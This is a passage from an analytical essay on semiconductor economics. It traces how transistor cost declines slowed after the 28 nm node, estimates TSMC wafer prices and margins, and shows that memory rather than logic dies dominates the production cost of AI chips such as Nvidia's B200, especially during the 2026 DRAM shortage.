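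The insulating layer under the transistor's gate, the part that switches the transistor on and off, was also nearing its minimum practical thickness. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) notes that the layer leaks significantly when it is less than seven atoms thick. The blog dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2007, when chip makers redesigned the gate with new materials such as hafnium oxide. Flamm dates the end of rising clock speeds to 2003–2004, when the speeds of Intel's desktop processors stalled.

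None of this surprised specialists. The online essay *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* quotes a statement in Dennard's early work that leakage in a switched-off transistor "does not scale as desired". It also describes a 1995 paper, co-written by Dennard, that predicted leakage would remain manageable until 2004.

Flamm's benchmark results for Intel desktop processors show how much the performance gains available to buyers slowed. From 1995 to 2000, performance on a single task rose by about 58 percent a year for whole-number work and 64 percent for arithmetic with fractions. Both rates dropped to about 33 percent between 2000 and 2004, and from 2005 to 2016 they were 17 and 25 percent, respectively. Transistors were still getting cheaper, so chip makers used them to add cores, which are separate processors on the same chip. Extra cores help only if programmers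 can divide up the work. If a tenth of a computation has to run in sequence, adding cores can't make the whole computation more than ten times faster.

Heat limits this approach too. Researchers whom Flamm cites projected that by 2018 a chip might have to keep as many as half its cores switched off at any one time to avoid overheating. In 2020 IRDS expected the energy per switch to fall by only about 11 percent per node, while its target was more than 30 percent. It forecast clock speeds of 3.1 GHz for 2020, 3.5 GHz for 2025 and 2.9 GHz for 2034.

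## Transistor costs since the 28-nanometre generation

Around 2012, companies that design chips but own no fabs began to complain that new processes were no longer making their transistors cheaper. The complaints concerned the 20 nm process, the successor to 28 nm, and came from some of the foundries' largest customers. Flamm lists Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, which all said publicly that the decline in their manufacturing costs had slowed or stopped. Nvidia and AMD acted on the complaint by skipping 20 nm altogether. They moved their graphics processors to 14 and 16 nm only in 2016, five years after the first 28 nm models appeared.

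In 2014 Zvi Or-Bach claimed that the cost of a transistor had stopped falling at 28 nm. Or-Bach runs MonolithIC 3D, which develops ways of stacking circuits, so he had a commercial interest in the idea that shrinking them no longer saved money. Better support came in December 2023 from Milind Shah of Google, who taught a short course at the International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM), the main research conference on transistors. Historically, each generation had cut the cost of a transistor by about 30%. According to Or-Bach, Shah said that this decline had "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat gen over gen".

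Google has its own AI chips made by outside manufacturers, so Shah may well have seen actual price quotes. But his chart sets the cost at 28 nm to 1 and gives no dollar figures. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes the cost as higher than in 2012 in one paragraph and as "flat or even increasing" in another. The difference between flat and rising costs is small compared with the gap between either and the old trend. If the cost of a transistor had kept falling to 0.7 times its previous level with each generation, five more generations would have brought it down to about a sixth of its 28 nm level.

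Intel's own figures, however, showed the cost of a transistor falling faster than ever at 14 nm, and a chart that the foundry GlobalFoundries presented in 2015 also showed continued decline. Flamm reproduces that chart next to one by the analyst Scotten Jones that shows costs rising after 28 nm, and argues that the two are compatible.

### How both sides could be right

GlobalFoundries counted what it spent on processing wafers. Flamm thinks Jones's chart probably also included what the customer spends before the first wafer enters the fab, on the chip's design and the set of masks that carry its pattern. These costs do not depend on how many chips the customer sells. Flamm cites Gartner estimates that designing an advanced chip cost under $30 million at 90 nm, $170 million at 28–32 nm and $270 million at 14–16 nm. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* gives a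 figure of up to $725 million for 2 nm.

How much this matters depends on how many chips are sold. Spread over one million chips, $725 million adds $725 to each. If the chip has 100 billion transistors, that is $7.25 per billion transistors, more than twice what the silicon costs at the wafer prices below. Spread over 100 million chips, it adds about seven cents per billion transistors. A phone maker and a small networking company could therefore pay the same price for a wafer, but a new process could lower the cost per transistor for the phone maker and raise it for the networking company.

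Research and development is another difference between cost and price. Flamm believes that Intel and GlobalFoundries both left it out of their figures, but a foundry has to recover it, along with its profit, from the price of its wafers. The processing cost of a transistor can therefore fall while the customer's price stays the same.

These differences don't fully settle the matter, because some foundries agreed with their customers. Samsung's director of foundry marketing said in 2015 that the cost per transistor had risen at 14 nm and would keep rising. GlobalFoundries expected 10 nm to disappoint as 20 nm had, and planned to go straight to 7 nm. Intel may have done better than the foundries at the time, or a change in how it measured density may have made its result look better than it was.

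The best independent series on foundry prices ends in 2010, which is too early to help. Byrne, Kovak and Michaels, whose index Flamm reproduces, found that the quality-adjusted price of a foundry wafer fell by 16 percent in 2005 but by only 8 percent in 2010. Memory chip prices provide an indirect check. South Korea's export prices for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, fell by 38 percent a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose by 2 percent a year until 2016. The trend clearly changed around 2012, but by then three companies made most of the world's DRAM, and weaker competition may explain part of the change.

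### Wafer prices and density by node

TSMC does not publish its wafer prices, so the usual figures are trade-press estimates, which HWCooling collects. Converting them to a cost per transistor requires a transistor density. For three of the nodes, the density comes from Nvidia's published specifications for very large chips: 8 billion transistors on 601 mm² for the GM200 (28 nm), 54.2 billion on 826 mm² for the A100 (7 nm) and 80 billion on 814 mm² for the H100 (a version of 5 nm). For later nodes, the densities in the table are the H100's multiplied by the gains TSMC states for a typical mixed chip: about 1.3 times for N3, 1.15 times for N2 and 1.07 to 1.10 times for A16, the 1.6 nm process that follows.

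| TSMC node | Price of a wafer | Million transistors per mm² | Price per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm (2014) | $3,000 (estimated) | 13 (reported) | $3.2 |
| 10 nm (2016) | $6,000 (estimated) | no comparable chip | |
| 7 nm (2018) | $10,000 (estimated) | 66 (reported) | $2.2 |
| N5 (2020) | $16,000 (estimated) | 98 (reported) | $2.3 |
| N3, lower version | $18,000–20,000 (press reports) | 128 (estimated) | $2.0–2.2 |
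| N3, higher version | $25,000–27,000 (press reports) | 128 (estimated) | $2.8–3.0 |
| N2 | $30,000 (press reports) | 147 (estimated) | $2.9 |
| A16 | up to $45,000 (press reports) | 159 (estimated) | $4.0 |

The last column shows the price of a wafer divided by the number of transistors that would fit on it, without accounting for defective dies or the wasted space at the wafer's round edge. The real price per working transistor is higher, especially for large chips.

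On these figures, the price of a transistor fell by about a third between 28 nm and 7 nm, so "stalled at 28 nm" is a little too strong. The fall took three generations (16, 10 and 7 nm), each of which saved about 12 percent instead of the traditional 30. After 7 nm the price stayed roughly level, and it may have begun to rise with N3. The 28 nm figure is from three years into that process's life, while those for 7 nm and 5 nm are for new processes, which makes the older node look somewhat cheap.

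Inflation also complicates the comparison, because US consumer prices rose by about 36 percent between 2014 and 2025. In constant dollars, a transistor at N2 is about a third cheaper than one at 28 nm was in 2014. That is a decline of less than 4 percent a year, far slower than the 20 to 30 percent a year that Flamm derived for the industry's best decades. The claim that the cost of a transistor "has not fallen since 28 nm" refers to prices that have not been adjusted for inflation.

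Density depends on the designer as well as the process. Lammers, reporting on the 2024 IEDM for Semiconductor Digest, gives 104 billion transistors for Nvidia's Blackwell processor, which is the count for one of its two dies. TSMC makes Blackwell on a later version of its 5 nm process. A lithography machine can expose at most 858 mm² at a time, so the die must hold at least 121 million transistors per square millimetre, 23 percent more than the H100. At the same wafer price, that alone would lower the price per billion transistors from $2.3 to below $1.9. Differences of 10 or 20 percent between rows of the table therefore don't mean much.

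### Why density gains shrank

Much of a processor's area holds SRAM, fast memory placed close to the circuits that use it, and some of the rest holds analog circuits and connections to the outside world. These parts have almost stopped shrinking. Or-Bach says SRAM density stopped improving at the 5 nm node, but TSMC's figures show a small gain since then. Lammers reports that N2 fits 38.1 megabits of SRAM into a square millimetre, against 32 for N5, an increase of 19 percent over two generations. If an N2 wafer costs $30,000, wafer prices rose by about 88 percent over that period, and a bit of on-chip memory became almost 60 percent more expensive.

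A simple case shows how parts that don't shrink hold back the whole chip. Suppose logic fills half of a chip's area, and a new process halves the area of the logic and leaves everything else as it was. The chip shrinks to:

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75

The chip's overall density rises by a factor of 1.33, although the density of its logic doubled. Logic now fills only a third of the chip. If the next process halves the logic's area again, the chip shrinks from 0.75 to 0.625 of its original area and its overall density rises by a factor of 1.2, so each doubling of logic density yields a smaller gain for the whole chip.

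Logic has also become harder to shrink. From 16 nm to 3 nm, TSMC used FinFETs, transistors in which current flows through an upright fin of silicon with the gate wrapped around three sides. Victor Moroz of the chip-design software company Synopsys explained at the same conference that lithography and etching leave random variations of about 0.6 nm in the width of the fins. Engineers can't safely aim for fins thinner than about 5.5 nm, because this variation would leave some so thin that they might collapse.

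At N2, TSMC has switched to nanosheets, flat layers of silicon that the gate surrounds on all sides. A sheet's thickness depends on how the silicon grows, which engineers can control to within 0.2 nm. This precision solves the variation problem without making the transistor much smaller. TSMC's Geoff Yeap, who led N2's development, described the gains over the previous node as 15 percent more speed, 30 percent less power and a factor of 1.15 in area, and presented energy efficiency as the main point of the process.

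Chip makers hope to increase density again by stacking one type of transistor on top of the other. For now, some designers instead split the chip and make the parts that don't shrink on older, cheaper processes. Tom's Hardware gives AMD's EPYC server processors as an example and notes that joining the pieces adds costs.

### From N3 to N2, calculated twice

N2 is only 1.15 times as dense as N3, so it costs the same per transistor if its wafers cost 15 percent more. Whether the estimated premium is higher than that depends mostly on the price assumed for N3 wafers.

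In the summer of 2025, the trade press reported that TSMC would charge $30,000 for an N2 wafer, 50 percent more than the $20,000 it was thought to charge for N3. Later reports put the increase at 10 to 20 percent. PhoneArena gives two pairs of prices for the smaller increase. One is $20,000 for N3 and $22,000–24,000 for N2. The other, from a Taiwanese news site, is $25,000–27,000 for N3 and $30,000 for N2.

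| N3 wafer | N2 wafer | Change in wafer price | Change in price per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $30,000 | +50% | +30% |
| $25,000–27,000 | $30,000 | +11% to +20% | −3% to +4% |
| $20,000 | $22,000–24,000 | +10% to +20% | −4% to +4% |

The first row is (30,000 ÷ 20,000) ÷ 1.15 = 1.30, and the others follow in the same way.

The second row looks the most likely for a customer choosing between the two processes in late 2025. Several reports give a price of about $30,000 for N2, including one from SemiMedia that still puts it roughly 50 percent above N3. The $20,000 figure for N3 seems to be an early price that kept being repeated. TSMC's N3 lines were full, and TechInsights' *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026) notes that the company now raises its prices every year. N3 went into production at the end of 2022, and three annual increases of about 8 percent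 would have taken a $20,000 wafer to $25,000. The evidence is thin, though, because only one report gives the higher N3 price.

This choice matters less for forecasts over several years than it seems to. If N3 rose from $20,000 to $25,000–27,000, its transistors became 25 to 35 percent more expensive with no change of process. A customer who bought N3 wafers in 2023 and N2 wafers in 2026 then paid about 30 percent more per transistor, as in the first row. Moving from N3 to N2 added nothing to the price per transistor because N3 had already become more expensive. The price held steady over the whole period only if N2 sells for $22,000–24,000 or N3 cost $25,000 from the start.

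### How much of the increase is margin

Wafer prices can rise because wafers cost more to make or because the foundry keeps more of the price. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs, helps to separate the two. TSMC's gross margin was 49.9 percent in the third quarter of 2017 (TSMC, 2017) and 47.6 percent two years later (TSMC, 2019). It was 59.5 percent in the third quarter of 2025 (TSMC, 2025) and 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (TSMC, 2026). It then fell to 66.4 percent in the third quarter, according to the October earnings call transcript in Zhang (2026), *台积电法说会* ("TSMC earnings call").

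The price of a wafer follows from its cost and the margin:

price = cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

The price is 1.91 times the cost at a margin of 47.6 percent, and 2.98 times at 66.4 percent. The rise in margin between 2019 and 2026 would therefore have raised prices by 56 percent even if wafer costs had stayed the same.

The company-wide margins give only a crude estimate of what a single process costs. They imply that a $10,000 wafer at 7 nm would have cost TSMC about $5,200 to make in 2019, and that a $30,000 wafer at N2 would cost it about $10,100. The price per wafer tripled and the cost nearly doubled, while density grew by a factor of 2.2. On these assumptions, the manufacturing cost per transistor fell by about 14 percent from 7 nm to N2, but the price customers paid per transistor rose by a third.

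N2 does not yet earn TSMC's average margin. Wendell Huang, TSMC's finance chief, attributed the fall in gross margin in the third quarter of 2026 mainly to the start of N2 production. The margin fell by 1.3 points that quarter, while N2's share of wafer revenue rose from 3 to 8 percent. If nothing else had changed, N2's margin would be around 42 percent, about 26 points below that of everything else TSMC makes. A wafer that sells for $30,000 would then cost about $17,000 to make, and the cost of a transistor would have risen by nearly half since 7 nm. New processes always start with low yields and underused machines, so the long-run cost probably lies between this estimate and the one based on the average margin. Margins alone can't show whether N2 will end up cheaper to make per transistor than 7 nm.

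In the year to the third quarter of 2026, TSMC's margin rose from 59.5 to 66.4 percent, which means that its prices rose by about 20 percent relative to its costs. Part of this rise came from the exchange rate, because TSMC sells in US dollars and reports in New Taiwan dollars. Each US dollar brought in about 7 percent more of the local currency than a year before, according to its revenue figures. Reported price increases for 2026 were between 3 and 10 percent. Together, the exchange rate and these increases explain between half and nearly all of the change. Fuller factories, better productivity and a more profitable mix of products presumably explain the rest.

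PhoneArena reported in 2025 that TSMC aimed for a gross margin of 53 percent, enough to keep investing in new capacity. Its margin is 66.4 percent. If the margin fell back to 53 percent with costs unchanged, TSMC's prices would drop by 29 percent. A forecaster who extends recent wafer prices into the 2030s is therefore also predicting TSMC's market power, usually without saying so.

But costs are rising too. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points over the next few years. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, has put the premium for chips from TSMC's American fabs at 5 to 20 percent.

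### A consultancy's estimate of cost per transistor

*Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) presents a model by the consultancy Creative Strategies of what it costs to make a billion transistors on a large, single-piece AI die. The estimate is about $5.4 at N5 and about $11 at A16, with a plausible range for A16 from the high single digits to the low teens. Bajarin says the cost per transistor was roughly flat through N3 and then rose. He is more confident in the direction than in the exact numbers.

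The estimated cost for N5 is more than twice the $2.3 price in the table above, although a cost should be lower than a price. This is probably because the model counts only transistors on working dies. A wafer has room for about 63 complete dies the size of the H100's, which together hold about 5,000 billion transistors. At $16,000 a wafer, that comes to $3.2 per billion transistors, or $5.4 if 59 percent of the dies work. The same calculation for A16, at $45,000 a wafer, gives $5.5 if all the dies work and $11 if half do.

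The model is consistent with the reported wafer prices if nearly half of all large dies fail. That failure rate may be too pessimistic. Flamm describes how chip makers switch off the faulty parts of a processor and sell it as a lesser model, so many dies that would count as failures under a strict definition are still sold. Better use of imperfect dies would lower both estimates, but it would change the ratio between them only if it helped one process more than the other.

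Bajarin's capital figures also show how much of the higher wafer price comes from the factory. He estimates that the capacity to process 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at N5 and costs $28–30 billion at N2 and A16. With the 20 percent yearly capital charge and 90 percent utilisation assumed earlier, capital adds about $5,900 to the cost of an N5 wafer and $10,400–11,100 to that of an N2 wafer. The increase of roughly $5,000 is about a third of the $14,000 rise in the wafer price. The rest has to come from materials, labour, research, early yield problems and margin.

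The capital cost is higher partly because TSMC can reuse fewer of its old machines. According to Bajarin, 60 to 70 percent of the equipment carried over at the last major transition. The share is now much lower because nanosheets need different tools, as does the power wiring on the back of the wafer at A16.

### Price increases for 2026 and 2027

Mishra's *TSMC to Raise Advanced Chip Prices 3%-10% From 2026* reports that TSMC told customers to expect higher prices for advanced chips every year from 2026 to 2029. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* connects the 2026 increase to the cost of fabs for N2 and A16. It estimates that higher prices could bring in an extra $9 billion, a little over a fifth of TSMC's capital spending in 2025.

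Talks about TSMC's 2027 prices ended in July 2026. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Plans Up to 10% Price Hikes in 2027* (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei, reports a base increase of 5 to 10 percent, depending on the customer and product. High-performance computing orders, which include AI chips, carry a further surcharge of 10 to 15 percent on volume beyond the customer's original commitment. Shilov's *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (2026) adds the two increases to reach its maximum of 25 percent. Prices for older processes such as 28 nm also rise by up to 10 percent, so moving a design back to one of them does not avoid the increase.

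For a customer who pays $26,000 for an N3 wafer, the base increase raises the price to $27,300–28,600 in 2027. An extra wafer at the full surcharge would cost about $32,500, more than the reported price of a wafer on the newer N2 process. From 2027 a buyer may therefore pay two different prices for identical wafers. For buyers planning to expand, the price of the next wafer matters more than the average price.

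TSMC does not comment on its prices, but it told TaiwanPlus that its approach is "strategic, rather than opportunistic" (*TSMC Declines To Confirm Report of 2027 Price Hikes*, 2026). The Standard's *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10 percent in 2027* attributes the reported increases to the rising cost of materials, equipment and overseas plants. The surcharge on wafers beyond the agreed volume is harder to explain by cost, because they go through the same machines as the others, and it seems to reflect scarcity instead.

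The reported increases grew in November. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) describes notices to Taiwanese chip designers of increases between 10 and more than 20 percent from the first quarter of 2027. This range covers TSMC and other foundries together. The research firm TrendForce forecasts increases of 5 to 20 percent, with the steepest on 200 mm wafers, which fabs use for older and simpler chips. July's terms are therefore still better evidence of the price of the silicon in an AI processor than the 20 percent in the headlines.

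TSMC has also reportedly tightened its payment terms. It sets a credit limit for each customer and requires cash for any part of an order above that limit. When it allocates capacity, it now considers customers' finances and the progress of their data centre construction. A young AI company with a large order and a weak balance sheet could be unable to get wafers even at the higher price.

Samsung, the second-largest foundry with 7 percent of global foundry revenue to TSMC's more than 70, has also raised its prices. ChinaTechNews.com's *Samsung raises foundry chip prices up to 15% amid AI demand* (2026) reports that 4 nm prices rose in July by 10 to 15 percent for customers in China and the United States and by 5 to 10 percent for those in Taiwan. Prices rose by 10 to 15 percent at 5 nm and by nearly 10 percent at 8 nm. The 4 nm line had been full since late 2025. Manufacturing cost cannot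 fully explain the increases, because they differ between countries for the same process.

Months earlier, Samsung had been cutting its 2 nm prices by about a third to win customers from TSMC, according to The News International's *Samsung hikes chip prices as AI demand outstrips supply* (2026). Its foundry business had been losing money since 2022 and did not return to a monthly profit until June 2026, so the discounts probably did not reflect low costs either.

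## Memory and packaging in the cost of an AI chip

TSMC's wafer prices determine only what the processor dies cost, and those are among the cheaper parts of an AI chip. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* divides the cost of Nvidia's B200, which contains two Blackwell dies, roughly as follows:

- High-bandwidth memory: $2,900
- Packaging: $1,100
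- Dies and memory lost when packaging fails: $1,000
- Logic dies: $900
- Circuit board, power delivery, assembly and testing: $500

The B200 carries 192 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 2.4 times as much as the H100, because its processors can do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can supply the numbers. TSMC joins the memory and the two dies using CoWoS-L, a version of its CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) process that connects them through tiny silicon bridges.

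These are all costs to Nvidia, so they include the profits of TSMC and the memory makers. The $900 for logic, for example, reflects the wafer price, not the wafer cost. The total excludes Nvidia's research, software and networking equipment, as well as its large profit margin.

### The simulation behind the estimate

Nvidia does not publish what it pays for parts, so Epoch AI estimated the cost with a Monte Carlo simulation. It gave each uncertain input a range, drew a random value from each range, added up the cost and repeated this many times. It assumed that 40 to 70 percent of dies work, with 60 percent most likely, and that 65 to 95 percent of packages work. It put memory at $14 to $17 per gigabyte, most likely $15, which comes to $2,880 for 192 GB.

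Epoch AI estimated the packaging cost from TSMC's advanced packaging revenue. It attributed 70 to 85 percent of that revenue to CoWoS and assigned Nvidia a part based on Nvidia's 63 to 70 percent share of CoWoS capacity. Because Nvidia's packages are unusually large and complex, Epoch allowed for Nvidia paying up to 1.3 times the average price for capacity. It then divided the total by 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips.

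A bottom-up estimate, based on a crude package layout, suggests that $1,100 may be a little low. In a separate dataset of AI chip components, Epoch AI prices a CoWoS-L wafer at $17,000 and lists the area of each memory stack as 121 mm². Two 800 mm² dies and eight memory stacks cover about 2,570 mm², and a 300 mm wafer has room for about 14 packages of that size. That comes to about $1,200 per package, or about $1,500 per working package if a fifth of them fail.

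Packaging losses are the least certain item. When a package fails, nobody can recover the dies and memory inside, so the working packages have to bear their cost:

loss per working chip = (logic + memory) × (1 ÷ packaging yield − 1)

With $3,800 of logic and memory in each package, a loss of $1,000 corresponds to a packaging yield of about 79 percent. Epoch AI's range for the loss, $420 to $1,700, corresponds to yields from about 90 percent to 69 percent. The loss should shrink as TSMC gains experience. Older and simpler versions of CoWoS reach yields of 95 to 99 percent, and at 97 percent the loss on a B200 would be about $120.

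### Rebuilding the cost of the logic dies

Epoch AI assumes that a wafer on TSMC's 4NP process, a member of the 5 nm family, costs $17,000. A wafer has room for about 64 complete dies of 800 mm², so at a 60 percent yield:

$17,000 ÷ 64 ÷ 0.60 ≈ $443 per working die

Two dies cost about $885, close to the published $900. The result depends heavily on yield. The pair would cost $760 at a 70 percent yield and $1,330 at 40 percent. The wafer price matters less. Using the median of $18,500 for 4 nm wafers in Epoch AI's component dataset would add only about $80.

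Each Blackwell die has 104 billion transistors, so the logic costs about $4.3 per billion transistors. Without defects or wasted wafer edge, it would cost about $1.85 per billion, so these losses more than double the cost.

Bajarin's model gave $5.4 per billion for N5. That figure fits a $16,000 wafer and dies as dense as the H100's, at about 98 million transistors per square millimetre. Blackwell has about 130 million. Adjusting for both differences gives:

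$5.4 × (98 ÷ 130) × (17,000 ÷ 16,000) ≈ $4.3

The two estimates agree, but this is weak evidence that either is right, because both depend on a yield of around 60 percent.

At TSMC's gross margin of 59.5 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the dies it sells for $900 cost about $365 to make, which is less than 6 percent of the cost of a B200. This is a rough figure, because the margin on one process can differ greatly from the margin of the whole company. The claim that wafer cost was stable referred to this production cost.

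### What a price rise adds

The whole estimate fits into one formula:

chip cost = (logic + memory) ÷ packaging yield + packaging + other parts

Logic and memory both have to pay for failed packages, so a price rise in either adds more to the chip than its direct cost would suggest. With a packaging yield of 79 percent:

| Part | Direct cost | Cost including losses in packaging | Share of chip cost | Effect of a 50% price rise |
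|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | $2,900 | $3,660 | 57% | +$1,830 (29%) |
| Logic dies | $900 | $1,140 | 18% | +$570 (9%) |
| Packaging | $1,100 | $1,100 | 17% | +$550 (9%) |
| Other parts | $500 | $500 | 8% | +$250 (4%) |

A 50 percent rise in the price of memory adds more than three times as much to the cost of the chip as the same rise in the price of wafers. The wafer price would have to rise by about 160 percent, to $44,000, to have the same effect, which is close to the highest price reported for an A16 wafer. Packaging affects the chip's cost about as much as wafers do. If TSMC raised its packaging yield from 79 to 90 percent, the saving would cancel a 50 percent rise in wafer prices.

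The trend that made transistors cheaper for half a century therefore directly affects about a seventh of the cost of making a B200, or 18 percent including the dies lost in packaging. If TSMC halved the cost of a transistor, as each new node did in Flamm's stylised history, the same chip would cost 9 percent less to make.

### The growing share of memory

The B200 is not unusual in this respect. Epoch AI estimated component spending on all AI chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon:

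| Component | First quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 63% |
| Logic dies | 14% | 13% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Other parts | 15% | 9–10% |

These figures include the dies and memory lost in packaging, so the B200 shares to compare them with are the 57 and 18 percent in the earlier table. Total spending rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. Memory accounted for about $19 billion of the $30 billion increase and logic for about $4 billion.

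The rise in memory's share is probably real. When Epoch AI varied only the cost of memory, the share was 48 to 56 percent at the start of the period and 60 to 67 percent at the end. The ranges overlap only if Epoch AI also assumes that its cost estimates for all the other components are off in the opposite direction.

The main cause was that designers put more memory on each chip. Nvidia went from 80 GB on the H100 to 141 GB on the H200, 192 GB on the B200 and 288 GB on the B300. The B200 also has twice as many large dies as the H100, which may be why logic's share hardly changed. But the B300 has 50% more memory than the B200. At $15 per gigabyte, that adds more than $1,400 to the cost of each chip before packaging losses, considerably more than the combined cost of the B200's two logic dies.

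### Why memory does not bring back a stable trend

HBM is a form of DRAM, which is also made in fabs. Its cost per bit is the cost of processing an area of silicon divided by the number of bits that fit on it, so in principle forecasters could forecast it as they once forecast the cost of logic. For decades, this approach would have worked. According to Flamm's price index, DRAM prices fell by about 45 percent a year between 1974 and 1985.

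For 2005 to 2016, Flamm sets the South Korean export prices from the previous section beside the country's producer prices and figures for flash, the memory that stores data when the power is off. All of the yearly changes below are in US dollars:

| Price index | 2005–2011 | 2011–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM, export contracts | −38% | +2% |
| DRAM, producer prices | −31% | −1% |
| Flash, export contracts | −27% | −13% |
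| Flash, producer prices | −29% | −6% |

Both DRAM series almost completely stop falling. A forecast made in late 2011 by extending the trend in export prices for five more years would have put the 2016 price at about one-twelfth of its actual level. By contrast, Intel's figures show that logic transistors kept getting cheaper through 2014.

A DRAM cell stores a bit as charge in a tiny capacitor. The cell is hard to shrink because the capacitor has to hold enough charge for the chip to read the bit reliably. Flamm notes that Micron, one of the three large DRAM makers, regularly told investors in those years about "scaling limits". Flash makers got around their own scaling limits by stacking many layers of cells on the same piece of silicon, which probably helps explain why flash kept getting cheaper.

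HBM also has layers, but they don't save silicon in this way because each one is a complete DRAM die. The maker stacks eight or twelve of these dies on a base die and connects them with wires that run vertically through the silicon. Each extra layer adds another chance of ruining the stack. If every layer has a 92 percent chance of going on correctly, a stack of eight works about half the time (0.92⁸ ≈ 0.51) and a stack of twelve little more than a third of the time. In May 2024 TrendForce put the yield of this vertical wiring at 40 to 60 percent in HBM3E, the generation of memory that the B200 uses.

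Besides slow shrinking, weaker competition may have helped keep prices flat. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had 80 to 90 percent of global sales by 2011. The decline in DRAM prices had also slowed before. Flamm's index fell by only 17 percent a year from 1990 to 1995, after a series of trade disputes, and then by 46 percent a year for the rest of the decade. A flat stretch is therefore poor evidence that prices will never fall again, but forecasters have no steady rate of decline to use.

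### The memory shortage of 2026

In 2026 DRAM prices rose faster than any of these historical averages would suggest was possible. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* gives figures from the research firm Counterpoint for the third quarter, when global DRAM revenue was 369 percent higher than a year earlier and shipments only about 4 percent higher. The average price had therefore multiplied by:

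4.69 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 4.5

DRAM prices rose 4.5-fold in a year because data centres wanted more memory than the three companies could make and buyers bid up the price, not because production costs rose that much. SK hynix had an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion won in the third quarter, an 80 percent margin, according to Park (2026), *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료"* ("SK hynix completes talks on next year's HBM prices and volumes"). Its prices were therefore about five times its operating costs.

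HBM prices lagged behind those of ordinary DRAM. Suppliers set HBM prices once a year, while ordinary DRAM contracts change every quarter. According to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding* (2025), Nvidia opened talks on its 2026 supplies in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power than suppliers. The first prices were low, and suppliers later raised them as orders grew. But annual pricing kept HBM prices from rising with those of ordinary DRAM, as TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) explains. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) found that by the second quarter of 2026, HBM was selling at nearly the same price as ordinary DRAM.

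That could not last, because HBM needs three to four times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM for the same capacity (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). At equal prices per gigabyte, a wafer of HBM brings in a quarter to a third as much revenue as a wafer of ordinary DRAM, so memory makers had a strong reason to make less HBM unless AI companies paid more.

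Sean reports that TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise from $1.67 per gigabit in 2026 to $3.70 in 2027, or from about $13.40 to $29.60 per gigabyte. The 2026 price is slightly below Epoch AI's assumption of $15 per gigabyte, as one would expect if Nvidia and others had agreed on prices before the shortage.

Part of the increase reflects a better product, because the next generation, HBM4, will make up 51 percent of shipments. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a range of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4 in 2027, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte. If HBM4 averaged the middle of that range, the other 49 percent of shipments would have to average about $25 per gigabyte, nearly twice the 2026 average. If HBM4 averaged the top of the range, the shift to it would explain almost the whole rise.

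Prices also differ by customer. According to Park (2026), *HBM4 헐값이라더니* ("They said HBM4 was going cheap"), the investment bank Cantor heard from industry contacts that SK hynix had agreed to sell HBM4 to Nvidia for $32 per gigabyte, to Broadcom for $36 and to AMD for $40. The report is second-hand, but all three prices lie within TrendForce's range. AMD would pay 25 percent more than Nvidia for the same memory, so a cost estimate for one company's chip may not apply to another's.

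With TrendForce's average prices in the formula and everything else unchanged, a B200 would cost about $6,000 at the 2026 price and $9,900 at the 2027 price. At the 2027 price, the memory alone would cost $5,700, and the logic dies' share of the total would fall to 9 percent. These figures overstate the rise for a real B200, which does not use HBM4. By comparison, the 5 to 10 percent increase in TSMC's base prices for 2027 would add about $60 to $115.

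Chip designers are responding by using less memory. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that Nvidia is considering eight-layer stacks for its coming Rubin Ultra chip instead of the planned twelve-layer stacks. An eight-layer stack costs 10 to 20 percent more per gigabyte because its base die serves fewer layers, according to Park's *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다* ("Average HBM price to jump 121% next year", 2026). But it holds a third less memory, so the whole stack is 20 to 27 percent cheaper. A forecast that extends the growth from 80 GB to 288 GB per chip could therefore be wrong about the quantity of memory as well as its price.

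Price increases for ordinary DRAM are getting smaller. TrendForce expects contract prices to rise 10 to 15 percent in the fourth quarter of 2026, and EconoTimes lists TrendForce's forecasts for the next four quarters as 5–10, 3–8, 0–5 and 0–5 percent. These increases would leave prices 8 to 31 percent higher at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. One reason for the slowdown is that long-term agreements now cap the price of nearly half of all purchases, as Yicai's *第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026) ("DRAM revenue up 24.5% in the third quarter") explains.

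Some forecasts of the effect on AI companies are hard to believe. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash would account for 47 percent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, while total spending grew by half. If total spending in 2026 is 100, memory spending would rise from 47 to 102 and all other spending would fall from 53 to 48. The cloud companies would have to spend 9 percent less on processors, buildings and power equipment combined during a construction boom. Memory's share may rise, but 68 percent looks too high.

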